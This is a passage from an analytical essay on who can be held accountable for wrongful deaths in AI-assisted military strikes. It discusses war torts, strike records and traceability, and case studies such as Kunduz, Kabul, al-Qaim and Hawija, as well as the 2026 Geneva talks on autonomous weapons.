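A larger weakness of state responsibility is that it applies only if the strike broke the law, so the electrician's relatives would get nothing under it if the commander made a reasonable mistake. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes to fill this gap with "war torts" (a tort is a civil wrong for which someone must pay compensation). States would have to pay for the harm they cause to civilians in war, without proof of anyone's guilt and even if the attack was lawful.

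This would suit the car strike well. The relatives would have to show only that the strike killed four civilians, not what the commander was thinking or how the software worked. It would also give the defence ministry a reason to reduce errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, reviewing each one for half an hour instead of 20 seconds took 494 more hours and prevented 55 wrongful strikes. At an invented wage of $100 an hour, the extra work would cost $49,400. If the ministry had to pay even $5,000 for each wrongful strike, the 55 additional strikes under the quick review would cost it $275,000.

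A rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, particularly if they were as low as these figures. Higher payments would reduce this danger but make states less willing to join the scheme. A state defending itself against invasion might also have to pay for lawful strikes on enemy troops who had deliberately moved into a town. The scheme could make the invader pay instead, but then someone would have to decide who started the war, and quick payment without arguments about fault is much of the proposal's appeal.

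Mako notes that victims who bring such claims often face state immunity, and that evidence about a weapon's design may be classified. Strict liability would remove the need for much of that evidence, but relatives would still have to prove whose missile it was and that the dead were civilians.

In 2015 Human Rights Watch warned that people who use or make fully autonomous weapons would probably escape both criminal and civil liability. War torts would address only the lack of compensation. A payment carries no condemnation, and a government could use it to avoid an investigation.

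## What command structures and records can establish

People who investigate a military strike have two advantages over most detectives. The chain of command set out in advance who had which duty, and cameras and computers recorded much of what those people did. On the traceability view, this is enough to find whoever is responsible for a wrongful death. The strongest version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

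1. Someone with authority approves every strike.
2. Remote and AI-assisted strikes leave more records than a rifle shot does.
3. People who delegate a task keep their duty to make sure that others do it properly.
4. So investigators can find out who is responsible for a wrongful strike.

### Who keeps the duty

At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026, the United States argued that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve the systems. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or something close to it. The American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026). It argued that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters,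 and that a fixed standard would handicap the US against enemies who ignore it. No single threshold suits every weapon, since a system that shoots down drones may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city.

Good faith alone would require very little, because an officer who honestly trusts a bad phone match has acted in good faith, and the Rome Statute already excuses him. The standard therefore depends mostly on the word "care", which means little until somebody specifies how much checking is enough.

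American policy on autonomy in weapons rests on Directive 3000.09. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. Under it, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons have a duty of care that includes following safety rules and rules of engagement, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline for the update fell in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*.

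The 2023 directive governs weapons, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it does not cover the use and testing of AI as such. In the invented car strike, the crew's missile was an ordinary guided weapon and the mistake came from phone-matching software, which the directive probably would not cover. The commander would still have to obey the law of war, but the directive would not have required anyone to test the matches. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring such software under the directive.

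In his DKI APCSS chapter, Lukas Filler defends the third premise. Under US Navy regulations, a captain answers for her ship even while she is asleep. If her crew negligently causes a collision, the Navy relieves her of command. Filler argues that a commander who delegates tasks to subordinates or software likewise remains responsible for them. This duty comes with the office and is much broader than the criminal doctrine of command responsibility.

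The example shows that a military can always name someone who has to answer, but that person may not deserve blame. A captain who trained her crew well and chose a competent officer for the night watch may lose her ship without doing anything wrong. Filler partly recognises this, writing that the Navy removes leaders for failing to build responsible organisations but does not punish them for every failure. Investigators can therefore use the chain of command to identify whom to question, but they still have to find out what that person knew and could have done.

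The first premise is true almost by definition when a human is in the loop, but this may change. In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

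### What a strike leaves on file

A drone strike can leave hours of recordings, while a soldier who fires a rifle at night may leave only a cartridge case and his own account. The second premise is therefore plausible, although the records that survive vary between units and systems, and each kind has its own gaps.

| Record | What it can show | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video | What the camera captured, and when | What each viewer's screen showed, including its picture quality and any labels on it |
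| Crew audio | Who said what | Conversations away from the microphones |
| Text chat | What analysts told the crew | Whether the crew read it or passed it on |
| Approval | Who authorised the strike | How long that person looked at the file |
| Civilian-harm estimate | How many bystanders staff expected to kill or injure | How sure staff were about the target |
| Software log | Which version ran and what it recommended | Which alternatives the software or the staff dropped |

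Investigators can fill some of these gaps by comparing records. In the Uruzgan case, the chat and audio showed that what the pilot told the ground force differed from what the screeners had written.

Investigators can compare records only if someone made them. Suppose the software in the car strike gave the electrician's phone a score of 93 and another phone 91, but showed the analyst only the electrician's. An analyst who had seen both scores might have doubted the match. If the log also keeps only the higher-scoring phone, an investigator will not learn that there was a close second, and the analyst will look more careless or more unlucky than he was.

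The dispute over whether Israeli officers spent only 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would be much easier to settle with a log of when they opened and approved each file. The log would show only the maximum time an officer could have spent reviewing a file, because he might have left it open without reading it. It could therefore prove that a review was too short, but not that a longer one was any good.

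Filler goes further and argues that AI can make decisions easier to trace than before. People under stress decide from memory, fear and incomplete information, and nobody can replay their thoughts afterwards. Software can store the information it used and the options it rejected. He is right that this is possible, but whether the software does it depends on what the buyer ordered, and the log still won't show why the commander agreed.

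### Kunduz, Kabul and World Central Kitchen

Three well-documented strikes show how much investigators can reconstruct, and how little this determines what happens next.

The American gunship crew that attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. According to the US military, the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing. The aircraft's data link then failed, so the crew could not send video or receive electronic messages. The target coordinates led to an open field, and the crew chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description.

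One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. At 2:20 a.m. an officer at Bagram took a call from MSF saying its hospital was under attack. Commanders needed another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. The attack lasted about half an hour according to the military and about an hour according to MSF.

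The officer who authorised the Kunduz attack had approved a different building. The first premise of the traceability view is true of Kunduz, since there was an approval, but this does not explain why anyone fired on a hospital. To find out, investigators had to look at what the crew and the headquarters did after the approval.

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The military had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours because it believed he was preparing a bomb attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". *The New York Times* then published an investigation that used security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace, and on 17 September the military admitted its mistake.

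Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and found that communication had broken down and that people had interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time. He found no violation of the law of war.

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone crew hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, one after another on a road in Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its movements with the army. According to the army's inquiry, soldiers thought they had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks, and a commander wrongly assumed that gunmen were travelling in the cars. The army called the attack a grave mistake that broke its procedures. The charity asked for an independent investigation.

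| | Kunduz | Kabul | World Central Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | 7 |
| Important records | Radio messages, coordinates and calls; the video link had failed | About eight hours of surveillance; footage from Ahmadi's workplace | Drone video; the route agreed with the army |
| Time until the military announced its main findings | 53 days; the full report took nearly 7 months | 66 days | 4 days |
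| Official finding | Some people broke the rules of engagement and the law of war, but committed no war crime | Errors, but no violation of the law of war | Mistaken identification and broken procedures |
| Sanctions announced | 16 people disciplined, including a general; no criminal charges | None | Two officers dismissed and three commanders reprimanded |

In each case investigators could work out most of what happened and who took part, but the amount of evidence doesn't explain the difference in punishment. Sixteen people faced discipline over the Kunduz strike, even though the gunship had lost its video link. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for the Kabul strike, although the military had watched the target for hours beforehand.

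These outcomes could all be right. People who break procedures usually deserve more blame than people who follow them and make a mistake, and the official findings put the Israeli officers in the first group and the Americans in Kabul in the second. But each military judged its own conduct. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders can't test his finding that the errors in Kabul were honest and reasonable enough to leave everyone unpunished. Speed doesn't show that an investigation was good either, because an army that announces its findings after four days may have had clear evidence or may have wanted to close the matter.

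People outside the military did more than the military's own records to correct the first American account of the Kabul strike. The drone video had been available since the day of the strike, but it took footage from another camera and reporters who went to the house to force the United States to admit that its account was wrong.

Most strikes attract much less attention than these. On 3 May 2023, an American strike in Syria meant for a senior al-Qaeda leader killed a civilian, Lufti Hasan Masto. Almost exactly a year later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that its forces had misidentified him and that many of the findings were classified (Cunningham, 2024, *U.S. Central Command finds 2023 U.S. airstrike in Syria killed civilian*). The investigators may know who made the error and why, but Masto's family can't find out from the published statement.

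### A forensic record needs someone to use it

Filler distinguishes traceability from accountability. He defines traceability, which he calls a forensic record, as the technical ability to reconstruct from logs and data how a system reached its output. He defines accountability as a moral and legal condition in which a person must answer for what they did or failed to do. An audit trail therefore "does not absolve a commander", but it gives investigators the evidence they need to hold the commander to account.

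Tracing what happened and holding someone accountable can each occur without the other. Said could trace much of what happened in Kabul, but nobody was punished. A navy can relieve a captain the morning after a collision, before anyone has examined the ship's logs. That is accountability of a kind, but without the records nobody can tell whether it is fair.

Records can make accountability less fair if they cover only some of the people involved. Filler warns of "moral car washing", in which leaders plead that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, and the blame settles on those below them. A strike file makes it easier to shift blame this way if it preserves every word the drone crew spoke but not the decision to use untested software. Filler wants investigators to be able to trace accepted risks, design compromises and operational shortcuts to identifiable people as well. He holds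 developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the rules and institutions around it.

This is a sensible division, and it would help in the car strike, where the contractor and the senior officer who introduced the software do not appear in the crew's recordings. It may not identify a culprit, because the records could show that all four groups took reasonable care and that nobody was to blame. Filler's view that any accountability gap comes from institutional choices and not from AI itself is a much stronger claim than the one about records.

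### The strike at al-Qaim

An American strike in Iraq poses the most direct challenge to the traceability view. On 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three US soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets (The National, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, 2024). She was referring to Project Maven, whose software picks out objects in images. Moore told Bloomberg (2024) that the software helped to find possible targets but did not verify them, and that a human checked every step involving AI.

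One missile hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. In late 2024 a report on civilian harm by CJTF-OIR, the American-led task force fighting Islamic State, covered that night's strikes near al-Qaim and in the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen. The task force accepted that two civilians had died but did not say in which country, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. In January 2025 an American general signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family. His brother says the family received no compensation from the US.

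When journalists asked in March 2026 whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a Central Command spokesperson replied that, after a comprehensive internal investigation, there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", as quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

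Airwars and Hehir (2026) both describe the statement more broadly than its wording supports. The quoted words concern only whether one strike belonged to the group that Moore was talking about. Airwars introduced them as an admission that the military cannot know whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Hehir wrote in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the department could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq.

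Even the narrow version is odd. Moore's number matches the number of targets Central Command announced for the whole night, so she was probably describing the entire operation. A list of that night's targets should show whether the car was among them.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military could not trace the origin of the intelligence behind the strike. She infers that it doesn't keep a record of its targeting assessments. Alternatively, the record may exist in a different office from the one that investigates civilian deaths. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that none explored the technology used to select the target. It is also possible that somebody had the answer but the spokesperson lacked access to it or permission to share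 it.

The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and the explanations call for different remedies. Under all of them, the inquiry into al-Rawi's death either did not establish how the target was first found or did not share that information. Even if the second premise is true and these strikes leave plenty of records, those records may not help someone who needs a particular fact.

The case doesn't undermine other parts of the traceability view. Central Command told The Independent that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm. It could only have checked these if it had some record of them, and presumably it also knows who approved the strike. But it couldn't or wouldn't trace the start of the process, where software might have drawn attention to the car.

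The case also doesn't show that AI killed al-Rawi, who was a bystander. The car may have been what the military thought it was, in which case the important failure was that nobody saw him or expected him to step outside. But if the software mistook an ordinary car for a military one, the vetting should have caught the mistake, and an investigator who doesn't know that software was involved won't think to ask how often it makes that mistake. The Independent cites American officials who said Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in some conditions.

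### What new records and notices would prove

Some duties to keep records already exist. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, has created a standard label for intelligence that AI produced. The agency's director described the label in 2025, more than a year after the al-Qaim strike. If the label stays attached when a targeteer summarizes the intelligence, it could show whether AI played a part in a strike, a question Central Command could not answer. It would not show whether the AI was right or whether anyone checked.

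Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon teams that use AI to help write software have had to record the models, versions and main datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An investigator could use this record to trace a fault in the phone-matching program to the tool that wrote the faulty code, but not to find out who approved a strike.

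Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs and recordings of the steps leading to each decision. A common way to protect a log is to give every entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. Matching codes would prove that nobody had rewritten the file after the strike, but not that its entries were true. If a reviewer falsely entered "verified", the log would preserve that entry with his name and the time, so he couldn't later claim that somebody else wrote it.

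Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering each AI system to an identified person or organisation. Each system would carry machine-readable legal terms, and a program would check the system's actions against them as the system ran. They argue that existing technical standards can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. Registration would close that gap for the phone-matching software by naming its owner. It would reveal little about what the owner knew, so a court would still need evidence of the test results and of who had read them.

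A Senate committee's draft defence bill calls for ultimate human responsibility over the use of force, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under such a principle, officers can't blame the machine, but the principle doesn't by itself create records for an investigator to examine.

All these records stay inside the military unless someone outside has a right to see them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) suggests a duty to notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the target and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that the government had identified who deployed and commanded the operation and had assessed proportionality. The underlying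 evidence would stay secret.

The proposal does not cover air strikes, but American law has a similar rule for some of them. The defense secretary must notify congressional committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers missions to kill or capture particular people. By contrast, the Pentagon reports its offensive cyber operations in quarterly briefings. The 48-hour notice proves that an operation took place and that Congress was told promptly, but it might not reveal a mistake that the military has not yet discovered.

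Most parliaments would have trouble receiving such notices. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that only the American intelligence committees, if any, could lawfully accept them today. Britain's committee can't examine an operation until the prime minister agrees that it is over. Australia's can't review particular operations, even past ones, so waiting until after a strike would not help. Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's rule, under which a minister can block a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

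They also identify a loophole in their own scheme. If the duty begins only once a government has formally established who commanded an operation, officials can avoid it by never doing so. They would therefore tie the duty to the authorisation, which must come before anyone can use the weapon.

A written notice is also easy to fake, so Malik and colleagues want the oversight body to privately question the people who carried out the review. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this works for secret operations, but it could expose cursory reviews that written records would not. A signed form confirming that a commander weighed the harm to civilians looks the same whether he spent an hour on it or a few seconds. He would find it harder to describe the evidence if he had never opened the file.

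## Whether the gap is made by policy

A government decides whether anyone can question its commander about a file he never opened. According to the policy view, decisions like this one, rather than drones and software, explain why nobody is held accountable for wrongful deaths. Lukas Filler takes the broadest version of this view in his DKI APCSS chapter, writing that any accountability gap AI creates comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology.

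### Filler's argument

His reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. People decide what a system may do, how thoroughly to test it and whether to use it.
2. They can refuse to use a system if they don't understand it well enough to foresee its effects.
3. Whoever authorises a system therefore answers for what it does.
4. Institutions also decide whether anyone investigates a wrongful death and what happens afterwards.
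5. So if nobody answers for a death, an institution either chose that result or carelessly allowed it.

The second step rests on a standard Filler calls epistemic competence. Under this standard, a commander who can't explain when and under what conditions a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate an attack to it. For this reason, Filler would sometimes choose a simpler weapon over a more sophisticated one. But he opposes a ban on military AI, because a commander who insists on a slower human process that kills more civilians has also chosen avoidable harm.

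The third step depends on what "answers for" means. Filler would say that a commander must take responsibility for every death he authorises, because even a justified killing leaves what Filler calls a moral remainder. But a commander who makes every reasonable check can still kill the wrong man, and then perhaps neither he nor any institution deserves blame. Such a death leaves an accountability gap that nobody chose, so "any" in Filler's thesis is too strong.

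The fourth step is a better basis for the claim that governments cause the other kind of gap, in which nobody is made to answer. One way to test that claim is to keep the technology fixed and vary the rules. No government has done this cleanly, but several have changed their rules or applied familiar ones to strikes that involved no AI. If nobody was made to answer for the deaths in those cases either, policy can create impunity on its own, though this would not prove that technology never does.

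### Four years of silence about Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb workshop in Hawija, an Iraqi town the group controlled. The explosives inside blew up and flattened the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The aircraft had pilots on board, and people had chosen the target.

The Dutch government knew from the start whose aircraft had dropped the bombs. Later that month the defence minister told parliament that, as far as she knew, Dutch aircraft had not caused civilian casualties in Iraq, although her ministry had already received an American report that civilians had probably died. In October 2019 the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed who was responsible, and a new minister confirmed it the following month.

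The coalition against Islamic State let each member decide whether to disclose that it had carried out a strike, and the Dutch kept quiet to protect their pilots and operations. So for four years the survivors had no government to question or sue. A commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the defence ministry had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information, and that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence. The ministry had said that footage of the strike no longer existed, but soon after the report it found the footage at an air base.

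A rule requiring each country to acknowledge its own strikes within a month would have changed most of this without any change to the aircraft. People could have asked about the Hawija strike while witnesses still remembered the night and the records were easier to find. The rule would not have saved the people there, because planners had underestimated how far the explosion would spread, and it would not have shown whether anyone deserved blame for that estimate.

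Secrecy about pilots is reasonable in itself, since Islamic State threatened soldiers' families. The Dutch could have named the country without naming the pilots.

### Militaries that investigate themselves

In December 2021 *The New York Times* published a review of the American casualty files, the roughly 1,300 assessments that Hathaway and Khan later searched for recurring errors. Military staff had rated 216 of the reports of civilian deaths "credible", about one in six. Investigators almost never visited the site or interviewed survivors. They often rejected a report because no civilians appeared in the strike video, even when people inside a building would have been invisible from the air.

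None of the released records contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. Honest and reasonable mistakes can kill many people, so this alone doesn't prove a cover-up. But suppose each of the 216 credible cases had a 5 per cent chance, independent of the others, of being partly caused by culpable carelessness, and that the assessments reliably detected it. The chance of finding no fault would be 0.95²¹⁶, or about one in 65,000. At 1 per cent, it would be about 11 per cent. So either culpable carelessness was very rare or the assessments were bad at finding it.

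The absence of findings of fault has a fairly innocent partial explanation. The assessments were mainly meant to establish whether civilians had died, and a finding of fault usually requires a separate investigation. But the military chose that focus, and it could have investigated whether anyone was at fault in the same strikes.

Self-investigation also distorts the number of deaths anyone has to explain. In 2017 Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who had visited strike sites in northern Iraq, reported that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their survey covered 103 strikes in a few areas, so the rate may have been lower elsewhere, but local differences are unlikely to explain a discrepancy that large.

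Congress lets the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on condolence payments to civilians, but in 2020 the Pentagon acknowledged 23 civilian deaths and made no payments.

### Building up civilian-harm mitigation and cutting it back

The casualty files and the 2021 strike in Kabul led the Pentagon to change its rules. In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved a plan for civilian-harm mitigation, the staff and procedures needed to foresee, reduce, investigate and answer for harm to civilians. The plan assigned specialists to the military's regional commands and set common standards for investigations. It also called for "red teams" to argue against the identification of a target before a strike. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train the commands and collect lessons.

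The plan changed the rules around the drones and software but left the technology alone, so it came close to testing whether policy creates the gap. But it produced little evidence. The United States carried out far fewer strikes in those years than during the war against Islamic State, so a fall in deaths would have proved little. Some old practices also continued, as the year-long wait for the findings on Lufti Hasan Masto's death in Syria showed.

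In March 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth planned to close both the new center and the office that ran the plan. Congress had written the center into law, so it still existed formally, but former staff say it lost most of its people. That September Hegseth told generals and admirals that the United States would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement". Critics later linked the cuts to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

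A government that cuts these posts loses the people who might have prevented a wrongful strike and the people who would have investigated it. Having fewer investigators makes it harder to tell whether wrongful strikes have increased. If half as many investigators confirm half as many deaths, official figures will improve even if the strikes have become more dangerous. Both critics of the cuts and those who claim the cuts did no harm therefore need evidence from outside the military.

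### Britain's missing baseline

Britain says it has confirmed one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. According to official figures released under freedom of information law, the campaign killed about 4,000 fighters between 2014 and early 2020. If both figures are right, British strikes killed one civilian for about every 4,000 fighters, which would be an extraordinarily low rate for a campaign that included the battle for Mosul, a large city. In 2023 an investigation by *The Guardian* and Airwars linked British forces to six strikes in Mosul that it said had killed 26 civilians.

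The ministry has generally acknowledged a death only when it has positive evidence of one. A camera above a collapsed house seldom provides that evidence, and British investigators did not routinely visit the sites, so the ministry generally treats unseen deaths as if they had not happened.

This matters for the British debate in 2026 about whether machines should choose targets. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, connects concern about plans for autonomous targeting with the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The connection is practical because Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only where it does at least as well as human soldiers, and a government can't apply that test without knowing how well its soldiers do.

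The official British figure for civilian deaths cannot show whether a machine is better or worse than human targeting. Suppose a machine killed ten civilians for every 4,000 fighters. By the official figure, it would look ten times worse than human targeting, although it might be much better. If the ministry then counted the machine's victims the way it has counted those of human targeting, it might find one death or none, and the machine would look almost perfect.

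Better counting would show whether automated targeting made mistakes more or less common, though not who was to blame for a particular one. But a minister who approved the system without any count could not later claim to have taken reasonable care, because he had no way of knowing what he was approving.

### The same strike in two countries' courts

On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike killed five men in Khashamir, a village in Yemen. Three were suspected members of al-Qaeda. The others were Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had just preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. The three suspects had come to the village to talk to the imam about his sermon. Two years later, according to the imam's family, a Yemeni security official gave one of them $100,000 in American banknotes. Nobody would officially tell the family where the money came from.

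The family sued in the United States, asking for a declaration that the strike had been unlawful but not for money. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, which keeps judges out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. The court relied on its 2010 ruling about a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that American cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. It held that judges could not second-guess the executive's decision to attack a particular target.

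Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the opinion and a separate one in which she asked who would check the executive if courts would not. She called congressional oversight "a joke", and a bad one.

Her complaint supports Filler's thesis but also creates a difficulty for it. Judges may have good constitutional reasons to leave targeting to elected officials. Members of Congress may reasonably assume that the military investigates its own mistakes, and officers may assume that their superiors in government will answer to Congress. The family gets no answer, yet no institution chose that result or was obviously careless in its own job. This is the problem of many hands again, with institutions in place of individuals. Somebody, most likely Congress, could still fix it by creating an independent body to hear such claims, but it is hard to call the current arrangement a choice when nobody designed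 it.

Relatives also went to court in Germany, because the strike had probably depended on Ramstein, an American air base there. Satellites over the Middle East are below the horizon for drone pilots in Nevada, so the pilots' commands travel by cable to Ramstein and then by satellite to the aircraft. In 2019 a higher administrative court in Münster ruled that Germany had to do more to check that American strikes using the base complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling the following year.

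The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint on 15 July 2025. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's violations of international law if two conditions hold:

- Connection: the situation has a sufficient link to German state authority.
- Danger: there is a serious risk of systematic violations of the law that protects human life.

The court did not decide whether relaying data through Ramstein met the first condition. It found that the second was not met, because the relatives had not shown that the United States systematically broke the law when choosing whom to attack.

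The German judges, unlike the American ones, considered the legal substance. But their test is of little use to a family who lost two men in a single strike, because one wrongful killing isn't a systematic violation and most of the evidence that could establish a pattern is in American files. The judgment made such claims harder to bring, though a later claimant with better evidence might succeed.

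Remote operation unexpectedly gave the relatives another government to sue, though what they could gain by suing depended on the law. A crewed jet flying from a ship would not have needed Ramstein, and the relatives would have had no German case.

### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, claiming that it carried drugs for a Venezuelan gang. The attack killed nine of the eleven people aboard. The other two held on to the wreckage until a second attack killed them about 40 minutes later.

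In late November *The Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody on board, and that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, had ordered the second attack to comply with it. Hegseth called the report fabricated. He said he had watched the first attack live but had left before the second. The White House said that Hegseth had authorised the strikes and that Bradley had acted within his authority in ordering the second. After Bradley privately briefed members of Congress in December, several said he had denied receiving an order to kill everyone. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, nevertheless said the order had been to destroy the drugs and kill the eleven people.

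None of these accounts mentions software choosing a target, though it isn't public whether software helped find the boat for the first attack. For the second, people could see the two men on video, and an admiral decided to fire. The dispute is about what one named official told another, so the quality of any algorithm has no bearing on it.

The legal question is unusually simple too. The Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. The government's defenders argued that the men might still have recovered the cargo or called for help. Many lawyers also reject the government's claim to be in an armed conflict with drug gangs. If they are right, the law of war did not permit even the first attack.

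The officials who could be responsible are known, there is a recording, and 40 minutes gave them ample time to think. Yet in December Hegseth refused to publish the full video, leaving the public with only competing summaries of what was said and seen. If nobody is held accountable for the deaths of the two survivors, it will be because of what the government chose to disclose and investigate. The case is much less useful for understanding the position of an analyst who never learns that a match was wrong, because everyone involved on 2 September knew that two men were in the water.

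### When speed makes the choice

Hawija, the casualty files and the boat strike all involve governments that could easily have acted differently. Targeting software is a harder case because armies buy it to produce many targets quickly, so rules that slow it down remove much of the reason to have it.

If an analyst needs ten hours to develop a target by hand, a required half-hour review adds 5 per cent to the work, and few officers would object. If software cuts the ten hours to one minute, the same review takes up about 97 per cent of the staff time spent on each target, and every commander can see that it is holding up the process. The software has made it tempting to weaken the review, which would be bad policy, because neither the rule nor the value of a civilian's life has changed.

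Competition adds to the pressure. Two armies might both prefer careful review, but each may drop it for fear that the other will. Filler acknowledges that rivalry with China has made hesitation look like a strategic liability, and that armies may field systems before they understand the systems' limits. If almost every army that buys the software ends up weakening its checks, it is misleading to say that the technology plays no part in the gap.

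Filler replies, as Wood does, that control can move to an earlier stage. The telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile also shortened decision time, and commanders responded by giving their subordinates authority in advance. He wants institutions to add "structural friction" before anyone uses a system, through testing, legal review and operational limits, instead of relying on someone to press a stop button.

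This works well for air defence, where the targets are distinctive and engineers can test the system against many examples. It works less well for suspected individuals, because no advance test can show whether a particular phone belongs to an electrician. Somebody has to look at the evidence on the day, which takes time. Filler's upstream control can set a minimum review time and a maximum number of targets, but a commander under pressure will want to relax both.

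A better reply is to separate decisions made before a strike from those made after it. The enemy may force a crew to fire within a minute, but it did not force the Dutch government to stay silent for four years or American investigators to leave witnesses uninterviewed. Publishing the name of the country responsible, opening an inquiry and paying a family do not delay the next attack. The need for speed therefore excuses some careless approvals, but very little of the failure to hold anyone accountable afterwards.

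Scale does affect how well strikes are investigated afterwards. An air force that carries out ten times as many strikes needs perhaps ten times as many investigators. If it hires no more, each report of a death will get a tenth of the attention. This is mostly a matter of money, and a defence ministry that can pay for 1,000 missiles a day can also pay for investigators to establish who was killed.

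States can also refuse a useful weapon together when each would find it hard to refuse alone. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies depended on them. That precedent is only mildly encouraging, since blinding lasers were never as valuable as targeting software is now. But it shows that agreements can ease competitive pressure, which is one reason the Geneva talks matter to the view that policy creates the gap.

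### What the Geneva talks say about responsibility

States agreed that ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and they have also held the talks on autonomous weapons under that treaty. Its expert group adopted a text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the text includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript made by speech recognition.

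The working draft from earlier in the year recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed this in March but added that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. The campaign is right to ask for more, because the principle that responsibility stays with humans rules out blaming the computer but leaves open which human should answer.

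States removed other parts of the text that would have helped investigators. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer mentions traceability, explainability, predictability or reliability. States also removed references to design and development, which left the text less clear about the people who build these systems. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. This was a clearly deliberate institutional choice, although the deleted wording would not have been binding.

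Türkiye told the session that nothing in the report should require states to disclose source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. It may have been protecting its arms industry from competitors, but the code and data could also help an investigator explain a bad phone match. Türkiye also said that the text creates no new legal obligations, and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law.

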